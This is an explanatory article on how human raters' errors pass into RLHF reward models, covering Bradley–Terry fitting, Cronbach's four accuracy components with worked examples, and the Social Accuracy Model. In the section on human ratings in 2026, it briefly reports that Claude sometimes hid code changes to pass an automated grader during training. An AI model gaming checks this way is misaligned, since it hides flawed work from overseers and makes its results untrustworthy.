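# Components of human rater accuracy in grading AI outputs, and the errors reward models inherit

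## How people's ratings of AI responses become a training signal

Rater accuracy is how closely a person's judgments of quality match the judgments that count as correct. Psychologists developed ways to measure it in supervisors rating employees and in people judging strangers. It matters for AI because companies pay people to grade the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and then train the models on those grades. A rater is anyone who scores or compares such answers, and a response is one answer to one prompt. If raters tend to err in the same direction, training can build that error into the model.

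Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's ratings of AI responses to train a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the technique to problems whose goals are hard to specify. For example, nobody has a formula for a good reply to someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation, but most people can pick the better of two replies. RLHF collects many such choices, trains a reward model to predict them, and uses the predictions as a reward for the model that writes the replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the process in detail for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model.

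### From a prompt to a grade

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 on example answers they wrote, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model generates text partly at random, so the developer can collect several different responses to the same prompt. If the prompt asks why bread dough needs to rest, response A might be short and correct, response B long, confident and wrong about the yeast, and response C vague.

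Raters grade responses under instructions that affect their verdicts. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer what the writer of the prompt wanted and to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. They prioritized helpfulness when collecting grades for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the same pair of responses could correctly get opposite verdicts at the two stages. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists cultural context, time pressure and ambiguity as other influences on verdicts. It also warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, which in the bread example means choosing B.

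Raters give their verdicts in four main formats. The most detailed is a score on a scale, which records how good a response is. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters scored summaries of Reddit posts on a seven-point scale for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Each of these is a quality dimension, one aspect on which a response can be good or bad. Summaries from the larger of the two models trained on human feedback got the top overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for human-written summaries. A head-to-head comparison would have shown which source won more often, but not that more than half of the larger model's summaries scored below 7. The weakness of a scale is that two raters who consider a response equally good may give it different scores.

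When a rater chooses between two responses, the data record only which one the rater preferred, not by how much or whether either was good. A choice between two excellent responses looks the same in the data as a choice between two terrible ones. Developers often reduce richer data to this form deliberately. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes how rankings are reduced to one chosen and one rejected response, and the size of the difference is discarded, because the result is easier to train on.

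A ranking records the order of several responses. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons are not independent. In a nine-way ranking, each response appears in eight pairs, so misjudging one response can make as many as eight comparisons wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found a related problem in training. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from each prompt together.

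A thumbs up or down, the format familiar from chat products, records whether a response met the rater's own standard, without comparing it to another response. The data doesn't show how high that standard was or by how much the response met or missed it. Two people can therefore agree about an answer's quality but rate it differently because one is harder to please.

In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and found that people give feedback through demonstrations, corrections and spoken or written comments as well as ratings. They regard pairwise comparison, the standard for language models, as a very limited way to give feedback. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pairwise comparison persists because it is simple and fits naturally into a probability model.

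### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced so that it outputs a single number instead of text. Given the bread question and response A, it outputs a reward, written r(A). The training data contain only raters' choices, not scores, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two.

The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives it in its standard modern form, which for responses A and B reads:

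P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B equals the sigmoid of A's reward minus B's reward. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% for a response whose reward is one point higher, 88% for two points, and 95% for three.

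Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). Suppose the reward model currently scores A one point above B. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap slightly. If the rater chose B, which is confident but mistaken, the loss is 1.31 and the update pushes the gap the other way about 2.7 times as hard. The loss depends only on the two scores and the rater's choice, so training treats disagreement with the rater as an error even when the rater is wrong about yeast.

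The formula also depends only on the differences between rewards, which matters for rater error. Adding ten points to the reward of every response leaves every probability the same. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore set the zero point anywhere, and they shifted all rewards so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

The model also assumes that each response has a single score for everyone, and it treats disagreement between raters as chance. InstructGPT's data offer a partial check. The researchers split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by raters in the group left out. The small gap suggests that the models had mostly learned something the groups shared. But all the raters were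 contractors screened and instructed by one company, and the test cannot distinguish a shared standard of quality from a shared mistake.

### Training the policy

The model that learns from the reward, called the policy, begins as a copy of the instruction-following model from the start of the process. For each prompt, the policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization in both OpenAI projects) changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage. Raters did not read the responses being scored, so training relied on the reward model's prediction of what a rater would choose.

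Such guesses are least trustworthy for text unlike anything in the comparison data. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. In Stiennon and colleagues' version, the full reward for response y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability of the response under the current policy, π_SFT(y|x) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made a response 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with an illustrative β of 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, which would reduce a reward model score of 1.5 to 1.2. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and practitioners call the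 penalty a KL penalty.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering and keeps its responses close to the kind the reward model saw in training. The penalty is the same for a policy that has become more accurate and one that has only become more confident, if both have moved equally far from the original model. It therefore limits how much of a rater's error the policy can absorb, but does not remove that error from the reward.

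Developers can repeat the whole cycle, with raters comparing responses from the newest policy. If the same raters also grade the final product, they are likely to approve of behavior the model learned from their earlier errors. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an OpenAI paper, calls this kind of evaluation "perilous". A good result shows that training fitted the model to these raters' judgments, but not whether those judgments captured what the developers cared about.

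### Human ratings in 2026

RLHF is now used alongside other training methods. In the September 2026 edition of the book, Lambert describes it as one part of post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate example answers. Preference training, where RLHF is the dominant method, mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. With AI feedback, a language model compares or scores responses in place of human raters.

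Anthropic's documents show that people still take part in training. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, Anthropic (2026) states that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The training material also includes synthetic data from other models, and post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behavior fits Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. In model summaries dated October 2026, Anthropic (2026) again lists synthetic data for its Claude 5.5 models, along with user data, which for the smaller models includes data from feedback and bug reports. Automatic grading has weaknesses too. The summaries mention training exercises in which an automated system graded Claude's programming work and Claude sometimes hid changes to the code in order to pass.

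None of these passages gives the share of training that rests on human ratings. The closest measure of scale is in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of the company's August 2026 Risk Report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 people had access to models through Anthropic's human feedback platforms without the usual biological-weapons filters, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, or some 2,700 per person. But an exchange is not a rating, and the total includes deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior, so the figure is a better guide to the size of the workforce than to the number of grades. For the most recent models, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in how the November system card summarizes training. This suggests that Anthropic still uses human choices in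 training, but how much is unknown, and other developers may use a different mix.

### What one accuracy figure hides

Projects that use raters usually report rater quality as percent agreement, the share of cases in which two people give the same verdict. In OpenAI's early work, Stiennon and colleagues reported that raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and that researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, reported 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group.

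Very different rating behavior can produce the same 72.6% agreement between raters. This rate would result if every rater independently picked the better response about 84% of the time on every pair. It would also result if all raters gave identical verdicts on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. More raters per pair would help a great deal in the first case but add nothing in the second, where the verdicts all raters share might also be wrong.

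Comparing a rater's scores with reference scores, which are taken as correct, does not show what kind of errors the rater makes if the result is a single number. Suppose four responses have reference scores of 3, 3, 4 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A lenient rater who ranks well gives them 4, 4, 5 and 5, which is one point too high each time but in the right order. A well-calibrated rater who ranks badly gives them 4, 4, 3 and 3. These scores are also off by one point each time, and their average is correct, but they place both weaker responses above both stronger ones.

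Both raters match the reference score 0% of the time, come within one point 100% of the time, and have an average error of one point. But if a developer converted their scores into preferences between pairs of responses, the lenient rater's preferences would all be correct, while the other rater's would train the reward model to prefer worse responses.

Reward models pose a similar problem. Their standard measure of quality, also called accuracy, is the share of response pairs they put in the right order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal rewards to the responses the policy is likely to produce. A less accurate model that spreads its rewards further apart can do better, and their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters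 supported this. Accuracy measures only how the rewards are ordered, not how far apart they are. For human raters, psychologists developed a more detailed measure that splits total error into four components and quantifies each one.

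## Four components of a rater's error

Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist at the University of Illinois, worked out this measure in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (1954), a technical report for the US Office of Naval Research, and followed it with a journal article in 1955. He was criticizing a popular kind of experiment in which one person, the judge, predicts how someone else will answer a questionnaire. Researchers added up the judge's errors and treated the total as a measure of "empathy", "social sensitivity" or "diagnostic competence".

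Several investigators had already noticed that these totals were inconsistent from one measurement to the next. Cronbach argued that this was because a total mixes several abilities and habits, some of which have little to do with understanding people. For example, Chowdhry and Newcomb asked group members to predict what percentage of their group would agree with various statements, and leaders tended to predict more accurately than the rest. The single score cannot show whether the leaders understood their followers better or simply used the right part of the percentage scale more often, perhaps because they were more willing, or less willing, to write down extreme figures.

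A study by Dymond, which reported that people who judge others accurately are also easy to judge, had a similar flaw. Cronbach pointed out that anyone who gives typical answers on a questionnaire will tend to appear to have both traits, even when paired with a stranger, because their guesses about others land near the average and so do other people's guesses about them.

Part of the difference between good and poor judges was also easy to remove. Lorge and Diamond asked judges to estimate what share of people would pass each question on an ability test. The best judges' estimates had an average correlation of 0.73 with the real pass rates, and the poorest judges' 0.56. After the judges learned how hard a few of the questions were, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.73, which suggests the poor judges had mostly lacked a reference point. Percent agreement between AI raters also combines different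 sources of error into one number.

### The four terms

Cronbach's method requires a rater's scores for several responses on several quality dimensions, and a reference score to compare with each one. Choosing the reference scores is a separate problem. Cronbach wrote of "Others" and questionnaire "items", which for AI ratings correspond to responses and quality dimensions.

Let y_oi be the rater's score for response o on dimension i, and x_oi the reference score. A bar marks an average, so ȳ_o is the rater's average for response o across dimensions, ȳ_i is the rater's average for dimension i across responses, and ȳ is the average of all the rater's scores. The same notation applies to x. The mean squared error per score is exactly the sum of four terms.

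Elevation error = (ȳ − x̄)²

This is the squared difference between the rater's overall average and the average reference score. It captures general leniency or severity.

Differential elevation error = average over responses of [(ȳ_o − ȳ) − (x̄_o − x̄)]²

For each response, the formula takes how far the rater scored it above or below the rater's own average and subtracts how far the reference scores put it above or below their average. A rater with a low value can tell which responses are better overall, and by how much.

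Stereotype error = average over dimensions of [(ȳ_i − ȳ) − (x̄_i − x̄)]²

Stereotype error involves the same comparison, but for dimensions. If a chatbot's answers are usually clearer than they are accurate, a rater with a low stereotype error knows this and roughly how big the gap is. Cronbach used "stereotype" to mean the judge's picture of the typical person, not prejudice.

Differential accuracy error = average over all scores of [y′_oi − x′_oi]²

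Here y′_oi = y_oi − ȳ_o − ȳ_i + ȳ, and x′_oi is computed the same way. The subtraction removes how good the response is overall and how high scores on the dimension usually are. The remainder measures how unusually strong or weak this response is on this dimension, such as when an answer's facts are much better than its general quality would suggest.

The terms add up exactly to the total because deviations from an average sum to zero, so the cross-products cancel. This is the arithmetic of a two-way analysis of variance, applied to the rater's errors. Cronbach summed over items instead of averaging, so his figures are larger by a factor of the number of items.

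Cronbach's names for the last two terms, "Stereotype Accuracy" and "Differential Accuracy", are easy to misread. Both terms consist of squared errors, so a high value means an inaccurate rater, and a perfect rater scores zero on all four terms. Other authors also use these names differently. In Kenny's *Glossary* (2024), stereotype accuracy is the extent to which a stereotype matches how its target behaves, so a high value is good.

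### A worked example

Suppose a rater scores three new responses to a question about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The form has two dimensions, factual accuracy and clarity, each on a seven-point scale.

| Response | Reference: factual | Reference: clear | Rater: factual | Rater: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

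Response A is right but a little clumsy. B is beautifully written but mostly wrong. C is wrong but fairly clear. The rater's six errors are −1 and +1 for A, +4 and +1 for B, and +3 and +1 for C. Their squares add up to 29, so the mean squared error is 29/6, or about 4.83.

The rater's scores average 5.5 and the reference scores average 4. The difference is 1.5, which gives an elevation error of 2.25.

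For differential elevation, the rater's averages for the three responses are 5, 6.5 and 5. A is therefore 0.5 below the rater's overall average, B is 1 above it and C is 0.5 below it. In the reference scores, A is 1 above the overall reference average, B is equal to it and C is 1 below it. The rater's deviations minus the reference deviations are −1.5, +1 and +0.5, and the mean square of these differences is 1.17.

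On average, clarity is 2 points above factual accuracy in the reference scores but only 1 point above it in the rater's scores. Each dimension is therefore off by half a point, and the stereotype error is 0.25.

The last term is computed from each score minus its response average and its dimension average, plus the overall average. The reference scores become +2 and −2 for A, −1 and +1 for B, and −1 and +1 for C. The rater's scores become +0.5 and −0.5 for A, 0 and 0 for B, and −0.5 and +0.5 for C. The mean squared gap between the two sets is again 1.17.

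| Component | Squared error per score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | 2.25 | 47% |
| Differential elevation | 1.17 | 24% |
| Stereotype | 0.25 | 5% |
| Differential accuracy | 1.17 | 24% |
| Total | 4.83 | 100% |

Subtracting 1.5 from every score this rater gives removes 47% of the squared error, which would look like a large improvement in a quality report, but it doesn't change the ranking. The rater still puts B first, with A and C tied behind it, while the reference scores put A first, B second and C last. A developer who wants the best of the three responses, counting both dimensions equally, still gets B, which is well written but has the wrong facts. If the developer only uses comparisons between responses, the correction makes no difference, because a constant leniency cancels out when two scores are compared.

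Correlation and rank statistics do not measure how severe or lenient a grader is overall, because adding a constant to every score leaves them unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined AI models that grade student essays, including 977 from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. On that exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model scored essays 30 points above the human reference, and the most severe scored them 189 points below. An exploratory analysis also found that severity varied with essay quality, so subtracting one constant per grader would not have fully corrected the scores.

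Cronbach's four terms can also hide which dimension a rater gets wrong, as the rice example shows. The rater's clarity scores are all exactly one point too high, while the factual scores are off by −1, +4 and +3. Yet the differential accuracy error is equally large for both dimensions, because subtracting each response's average spreads a mistake about facts over the clarity score as well. Someone who saw only the four totals could not tell that this rater needs to check facts but can keep scoring clarity the same way. Cronbach later turned to analyzing each trait separately. For AI ratings it makes sense to report both the four terms and the plain errors by dimension, since computing the latter takes no extra work.

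### Spread and correlation

Two raters can have the same differential elevation error for different reasons. One may put the responses in the wrong order. The other may get the order right but exaggerate the differences. Cronbach separated these causes with the standard formula for the variance of a difference:

differential elevation error = s_y² + s_x² − 2 · r · s_y · s_x

Here s_y is the standard deviation of the rater's response averages (how far apart the rater places the responses), s_x is the standard deviation of the true averages, and r is the correlation between the two sets of averages. In the rice example, s_y² is 0.50, s_x² is 0.67 and r is exactly zero, so the rater's overall ranking contains no information about the true one. If the rater had given all three responses the same overall score, the error would have fallen from 1.17 to 0.67.

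Differential accuracy error splits in the same way, one dimension at a time. For factual accuracy, the correlation is 0.87, which is good, but the rater's spread is 0.41 and the true spread is 1.41. The rater noticed that facts were A's strong point and barely let it affect the score. So the two values of 1.17 in the table come from nearly opposite faults, and only the split reveals them. (Three responses are far too few for a trustworthy correlation, of course, and with only two dimensions the clarity figures are a mirror image.)

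The formula also shows how widely a rater ought to spread the scores. Suppose the rater's correlation with the truth is fixed, because it depends on skill, but the spread is open to choice. Differentiating the error with respect to s_y gives 2s_y − 2 · r · s_x, which is zero when

s_y = r · s_x

The best spread is the true spread multiplied by the correlation. Only a perfect judge should differentiate as much as the responses really differ. With a correlation of 0.4 and a true standard deviation of 1.5, the results are:

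| Rater's spread | Squared error |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (the true spread) | 2.70 |
| 1.2 | 2.25 |
| 0.6 (the best spread) | 1.89 |
| 0 (same score for everything) | 2.25 |

A rater with modest skill who uses the full range does worse than one who gives every output the same score. The break-even point is twice the best spread, here 1.2. Spreading scores as widely as the true scores vary is therefore better than giving every output the same score only if their correlation with the true scores is above 0.5.

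Cronbach gave the example of a teacher estimating pupils' IQs. The teacher may know that IQs have a standard deviation of about 16 and try to reproduce it in the estimates, but this is unwise unless the teacher judges perfectly. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.4 with the pupils' actual IQs, the rule gives a standard deviation of 6.4 for the estimates. Contrary to the teacher training of his day, Cronbach concluded that a teacher who knows little about how pupils differ should probably use a method that suits the typical pupil, because drastic adjustments based on weak evidence can do harm. He also noted that psychologists had counted the pull toward the middle of the scale as a source of inaccuracy, although it can sometimes reduce error.

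He illustrated this with a small data set from Cornell University. Eight candidates for interviewing jobs interviewed one another, then predicted how their partners would answer eight questions about the conversation, each on a four-point scale. Candidate 8 was excellent at predicting which questions would get higher answers, with a correlation of 0.92, but overestimated how much the questions' averages would vary. The candidate's predictions implied a standard deviation of 0.76, and the actual figure was 0.44. By the formula, that gives a squared error of about 0.16 per question. Expecting no differences between the questions would have given an error of 0.19, so candidate 8's skill at ordering them reduced the error only slightly.

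The rule minimizes squared error. Cronbach could not work out the exact conditions for other measures of error, though he expected something similar. If a developer uses scores only to decide which response is better, the spread of the scores doesn't matter as long as their order is preserved. But following the rule on a whole-number scale may lose that order. If quality follows a bell curve and a rater aims for a standard deviation of 0.6 around the middle of a seven-point scale, about 60% of responses would get a 4, and the scores would no longer show which of those is better. It is safer to let raters use the scale freely and shrink the scores afterwards, because a developer can't recover an order that was never recorded.

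Raters can also rank outputs similarly while disagreeing widely about how much better one is than another. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a person and an AI judge scored computer code before and after a language model had made it more readable. Their rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.77, but the AI judge reported an improvement 2.8 times as large. Nearly all the disagreement was about the original code. For the clarity of names, the person gave it 2.05 on average and the AI judge 1.10, while their averages for the improved code were 4.60 and 4.65. Without reference scores, we can't tell which of them was wrong about the original. The paper recommends checking AI judges on the size of the effects they report as well as on ranking.

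### Whether accuracy is one skill

Evidence from psychology suggests that raters who do well on one component do not necessarily do well on the others, so a single score is a poor shortcut. Borman's *Individual Differences Correlates of Accuracy in Evaluating Others' Performance Effectiveness* (1979) applied Cronbach's components to ratings of job performance. He cited a 1964 study by Cline, which found that people's scores on the four components were barely correlated. Borman concluded that a general ability to rate others accurately does not seem to exist.

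A rater who seems consistently skilled may just have a stable rating habit. In the Cornell data, the differential accuracy error was quite consistent across questions, with a reliability of 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When Cronbach tested its parts, the spread of a candidate's predictions had a reliability of 0.79, but the correlation, which reflects insight into particular people, had a reliability of 0.18. Some candidates were reliably inaccurate because they exaggerated differences every time. A sample of eight people is weak evidence, and Cronbach called the data illustrative, but Crow and Hammond reported something similar in 1957. According to Borman, they found that people's rating habits were stable across situations, and that once they removed these habits, the reliability of what was left dropped to near zero.

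This suggests that AI developers should be cautious about entrance tests for raters. A candidate may pass because their habits happen to suit the test responses, and may not do as well on a different set. This is an inference from research on people judging other people, and no study has yet confirmed it for people grading AI outputs.

Borman argued that in most situations differential accuracy is the only appropriate index, because what matters is usually whether the rater can put people in the right order on some dimension. He had 146 students rate videotaped recruiters and managers, and he scored the students' accuracy on this index alone. However, he described it as the correlation between a rater's scores and the true scores on one dimension, which differs slightly from Cronbach's term because Cronbach first subtracts each person's overall level.

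The difference is large in the rice example. Borman's correlation is 0.19 for factual accuracy and 1.00 for clarity, which fits what the rater did. Cronbach's is 0.87 for both. A developer who followed Borman's advice but used Cronbach's formula would conclude that this rater is good, although the rater's overall ranking is worthless. If the purpose is to choose the better response, the assessment has to include differential elevation. Later research on job ratings has kept it. For example, *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating*, in which participants rated seven people on videotape, used both differential elevation and differential accuracy.

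### The Social Accuracy Model

Three decades after Cronbach's report, Funder (1987), in *Errors and Mistakes*, observed that laboratory research on error in social judgment had largely supplanted research on accuracy itself. A more recent method brings the two together. Jeremy Biesanz published it in 2010 as the Social Accuracy Model, and it replaces Cronbach's sums of squares with a regression. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, give the basic equation, which in the notation used above is

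y_oi = β₀ + β₁ · x̄_i + β₂ · (x_oi − x̄_i) + remainder

The equation predicts a judge's rating of person o on trait i from x̄_i, the average person's score on that trait, and from how far person o departs from that average. The slope β₁ is normative accuracy, which is knowing what people are typically like. The slope β₂ is distinctive accuracy, which is knowing how this person differs. Because these are slopes rather than errors, a higher value generally means a more accurate judge.

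Human, Sandstrom and colleagues (2012), in *Accurate First Impressions Leave a Lasting Impression*, explain the distinction with an example in which Jane rates Susie. Susie considers herself more talkative than reliable, and Jane agrees. If most people are more talkative than reliable, Jane could be right without having learned anything about Susie. Jane shows distinctive accuracy only if her ratings reflect how Susie differs from the average person.

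*Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* distinguishes trait accuracy, which is telling people apart on one trait, from profile accuracy, which is telling one person's stronger traits from their weaker ones. Researchers typically measure profile accuracy by correlating a judge's ratings of a person with that person's self-ratings. A judge who describes everyone as the average person can score well on this correlation, because most people resemble the average.

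Judges rely heavily on the average. Tissera and colleagues had 547 students talk in pairs for two or three minutes and then rate each other on 24 items. Over 2,851 pairings, the normative slope was 0.82 and the distinctive slope was 0.09, so when a student's self-rating on a trait was one point above average, partners rated that student only 0.09 points higher. Other studies of first impressions have found normative slopes between 0.75 and 0.96 and distinctive slopes between 0.07 and 0.21. Both can be lower when judges have less information. Jiwa, Elsaadawy and Carlson (2025), in *Who Did I Swipe On?*, asked 196 judges to rate the personalities behind online dating profiles and found a normative slope of 0.44 and a distinctive slope of 0.04.

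A low distinctive slope does not necessarily mean poor insight, because a slope combines correlation with spread. For a single trait, the slope equals r · s_y / s_x, so a judge who follows Cronbach's rule and sets s_y to r · s_x has a slope of r². With a correlation of 0.3, hedging exactly as much as the rule recommends gives a slope of 0.09. A slope far below 1 therefore does not prove that a judge made a mistake, though the studies do not show that students hedge this well.

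The normative slope is harder to interpret. People describe themselves as more kind than hostile, so the average self-description is flattering, and a generous judge will match it without knowing what the typical person is like. Human and colleagues found a slope of 0.90 for the average profile and called it positive bias. Tissera and colleagues called the equivalent slope normative accuracy, then tried to separate accuracy from bias by adding ratings of how desirable each trait is. The desirability slope was 0.73 and the normative slope was only 0.35, although they had also changed the reference scores from self-ratings alone to self-ratings combined with ratings by friends and relatives. Much of what had looked like knowledge of the typical person was probably generosity. Jiwa and colleagues didn't attempt the separation because the average and desirable profiles were too similar, with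 a correlation of 0.94 for self-descriptions.

The slopes may even move in opposite directions. Drawing on an older model of how people form impressions, *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* predicts that judges who try to be accurate will match the individual better and the average person less well. If that holds for raters of AI responses, telling them to be careful could improve their ratings but lower a score that rewards resemblance to the average.

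### Applying the model to AI responses

These are all studies of people, but both slopes have counterparts for AI responses. A rater who has read several hundred answers from one chatbot knows that they are nearly always clear but less often correct. The rater could give each new answer 6 for clarity and 4 for factual accuracy without reading it, and would often be close. That would produce a high normative slope and a distinctive slope of zero. A rater with distinctive accuracy would notice when an answer, unlike most, gets the storage time for rice wrong. Separating the two slopes could help developers find raters who have stopped reading, since such raters might still agree well with the reference scores.

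For the rater in the rice example, the normative slope is 0.50 and the distinctive slope is 0.19. The rater picks up half of the usual gap between clarity and factual accuracy, and about a fifth of what is distinctive about each response. The leniency of 1.5 points goes into β₀ and affects neither slope. Distinctive accuracy is broader than Cronbach's last term because it includes how good a response is overall. If we first subtract each response's own average, only Cronbach's differential accuracy remains, and the slope becomes 0.25.

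Generosity is less of a problem in grading AI responses than in personality research. A personality questionnaire contains both flattering and unflattering traits, so a generous judge raises some scores and lowers others, which makes the ratings resemble the average profile. On a form for AI responses, a high score is normally good on every dimension, so a generous rater raises all the scores, and β₀ captures most of the effect.

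The model can also show which responses are hard to judge. It lets the slopes vary by judge and by the person judged, and Kenny calls these two kinds of variation perceiver accuracy and target accuracy. For AI ratings, low distinctive accuracy on a group of responses, whoever rates them, would suggest that the task is too difficult for the available raters, so replacing individual raters would do little good.

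The analogy is weakest in the source of the reference scores. Most of these studies use a person's self-description as the reference, sometimes combined with descriptions from friends and family. An AI response has no self-description, so its reference scores have to come from someone else's judgment or an external check. If they come from people who share the rater's misconceptions, a high distinctive slope will only show that the rater and those people share them.

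The distinctive slope also depends on what the analysis treats as typical. Human and colleagues took their average profile from 380 students at the same university as their participants, a reasonably uniform group. Responses to different prompts are much less uniform. Suppose half the responses answer arithmetic questions, with an average factual score of 6, and half answer history questions, with an average of 4, and that scores within each subject have a standard deviation of 1. A rater who looks only at the subject, giving 6 to every arithmetic response and 4 to every history response, gets a distinctive slope of 0.50 on that dimension if the analysis uses one average for all responses. That is more than twice the highest figure from the face-to-face studies.

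Computing the average separately for each kind of prompt fixes this, though comparing several responses to the same prompt is better. In the arithmetic and history case, the slope then falls to its correct value of zero. But averages over a handful of responses are unreliable, and so are slopes computed from a form with only three or four dimensions, compared with around twenty in the personality studies. The average also has to be current, because a policy in training can become more fluent or more accurate within days, whereas a student population changes little in a semester. A rater who knows what the policy's responses were typically like last month may be wrong about them now.

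## What counts as the correct rating

Each of Cronbach's four components compares a rater's scores with reference scores, so a mistake in the reference looks like a mistake by the rater. In the rice example, response A had a reference score of 6 for factual accuracy, and the rater gave it 5. If the experts who set the reference scores were wrong and A deserved a 2, the rater was three points too generous instead of one point too harsh, and we couldn't tell this from the rater's scores alone.

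Researchers who studied job performance had to decide what counts as a correct rating long before AI developers did, because no instrument measures how well a manager handles an angry employee. They built reference scores from expert opinion, and much of the criticism they received also applies to AI ratings.

### Reference scores for job performance

Borman (1977), in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, used the average ratings of 14 experts as the reference for his student raters. The students rated tapes of actors playing recruiters and managers, so he could decide in advance how good each performance should be. Borman described the procedure in his 1979 article. Five specialists estimated how strongly the skills needed in each job correlate in real life. He then generated score profiles with those correlations, an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on seven-point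 scales. Scriptwriters turned the profiles into 16 scenes of five to nine minutes, half about recruiters and half about managers.

Seven of the experts were graduate students and seven were practicing industrial psychologists. Borman asked them to study the scripts beforehand and gave them time to review their notes. Their ratings agreed very closely, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts also distinguished between a performer's stronger and weaker skills much better than raters in earlier studies had. Measuring differential accuracy requires these distinctions, because a reference that gives each person the same score on every dimension can't be used to check whether a rater noticed differences between that person's skills.

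Borman also compared the experts' averages with the scores the scripts were meant to produce, and found a median correlation of 0.91 across the 13 dimensions. This is better evidence than the 0.97, because experts who share a misconception can agree perfectly with each other but are less likely to match scores that someone else set before filming. The two sources were not fully independent, though, because the experts knew the scripts, and some had written scripts or acted in the scenes, although nobody rated their own performance.

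On one dimension the correlation was only 0.42, so a student's measured accuracy there would depend heavily on which source counted as correct. Borman used the experts' averages throughout, which makes sense if an actor's performance differed from the script.

In 1988, Sulsky and Balzer criticized how researchers produced such "true scores". Studies defined them differently, and experts did not always agree. The procedure also did not match the concept, because a true score is supposed to be a person's actual level of performance, and an average of expert ratings is a summary of opinions.

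Later authors added a statistical objection. Accuracy measures use the difference between two sets of scores, and such differences are often unreliable. If both sets have the same spread, the standard formula is

reliability of the difference = [(r_yy + r_xx)/2 − r_xy] / (1 − r_xy)

Here r_yy is the reliability of the rater's scores, r_xx is the reliability of the reference scores, and r_xy is the correlation between the two. If the rater's reliability is 0.80, the reference's is 0.97, and their scores correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the difference is 0.77. If the scores correlate at 0.8, that reliability drops to about 0.43. The closer a rater comes to the reference, the more of the remaining difference is noise, so a company that ranks its best raters by their errors on a short test may be ranking them mostly by luck.

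Some of these objections have good answers. Using more responses reduces the noise. The Social Accuracy Model estimates slopes instead of subtracting one score from another, although it still needs a reference. Borman's study shows that well-prepared experts can agree, at least about scenes written to display particular skills.

*Criterion issues in performance appraisal research* (1991) distinguishes accuracy about specific behaviors from accuracy in judgments or classifications, and argues that neither is best in every situation. An earlier experiment, *Relationship between observational accuracy and accuracy in evaluating performance* (1982), measured both. Forty-four students watched four lecturers on video, rated how often each lecturer showed certain behaviors, and evaluated their teaching. Accuracy on the two tasks was related for every component except stereotype accuracy. The behaviors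 were chosen for being clear and relevant, while evaluating teaching took more abstract judgment. The equivalent distinction in AI ratings is between counting the false statements in a response and scoring its helpfulness. A reference count is easier to defend than a reference score for helpfulness, but it covers less of what a developer wants to know.

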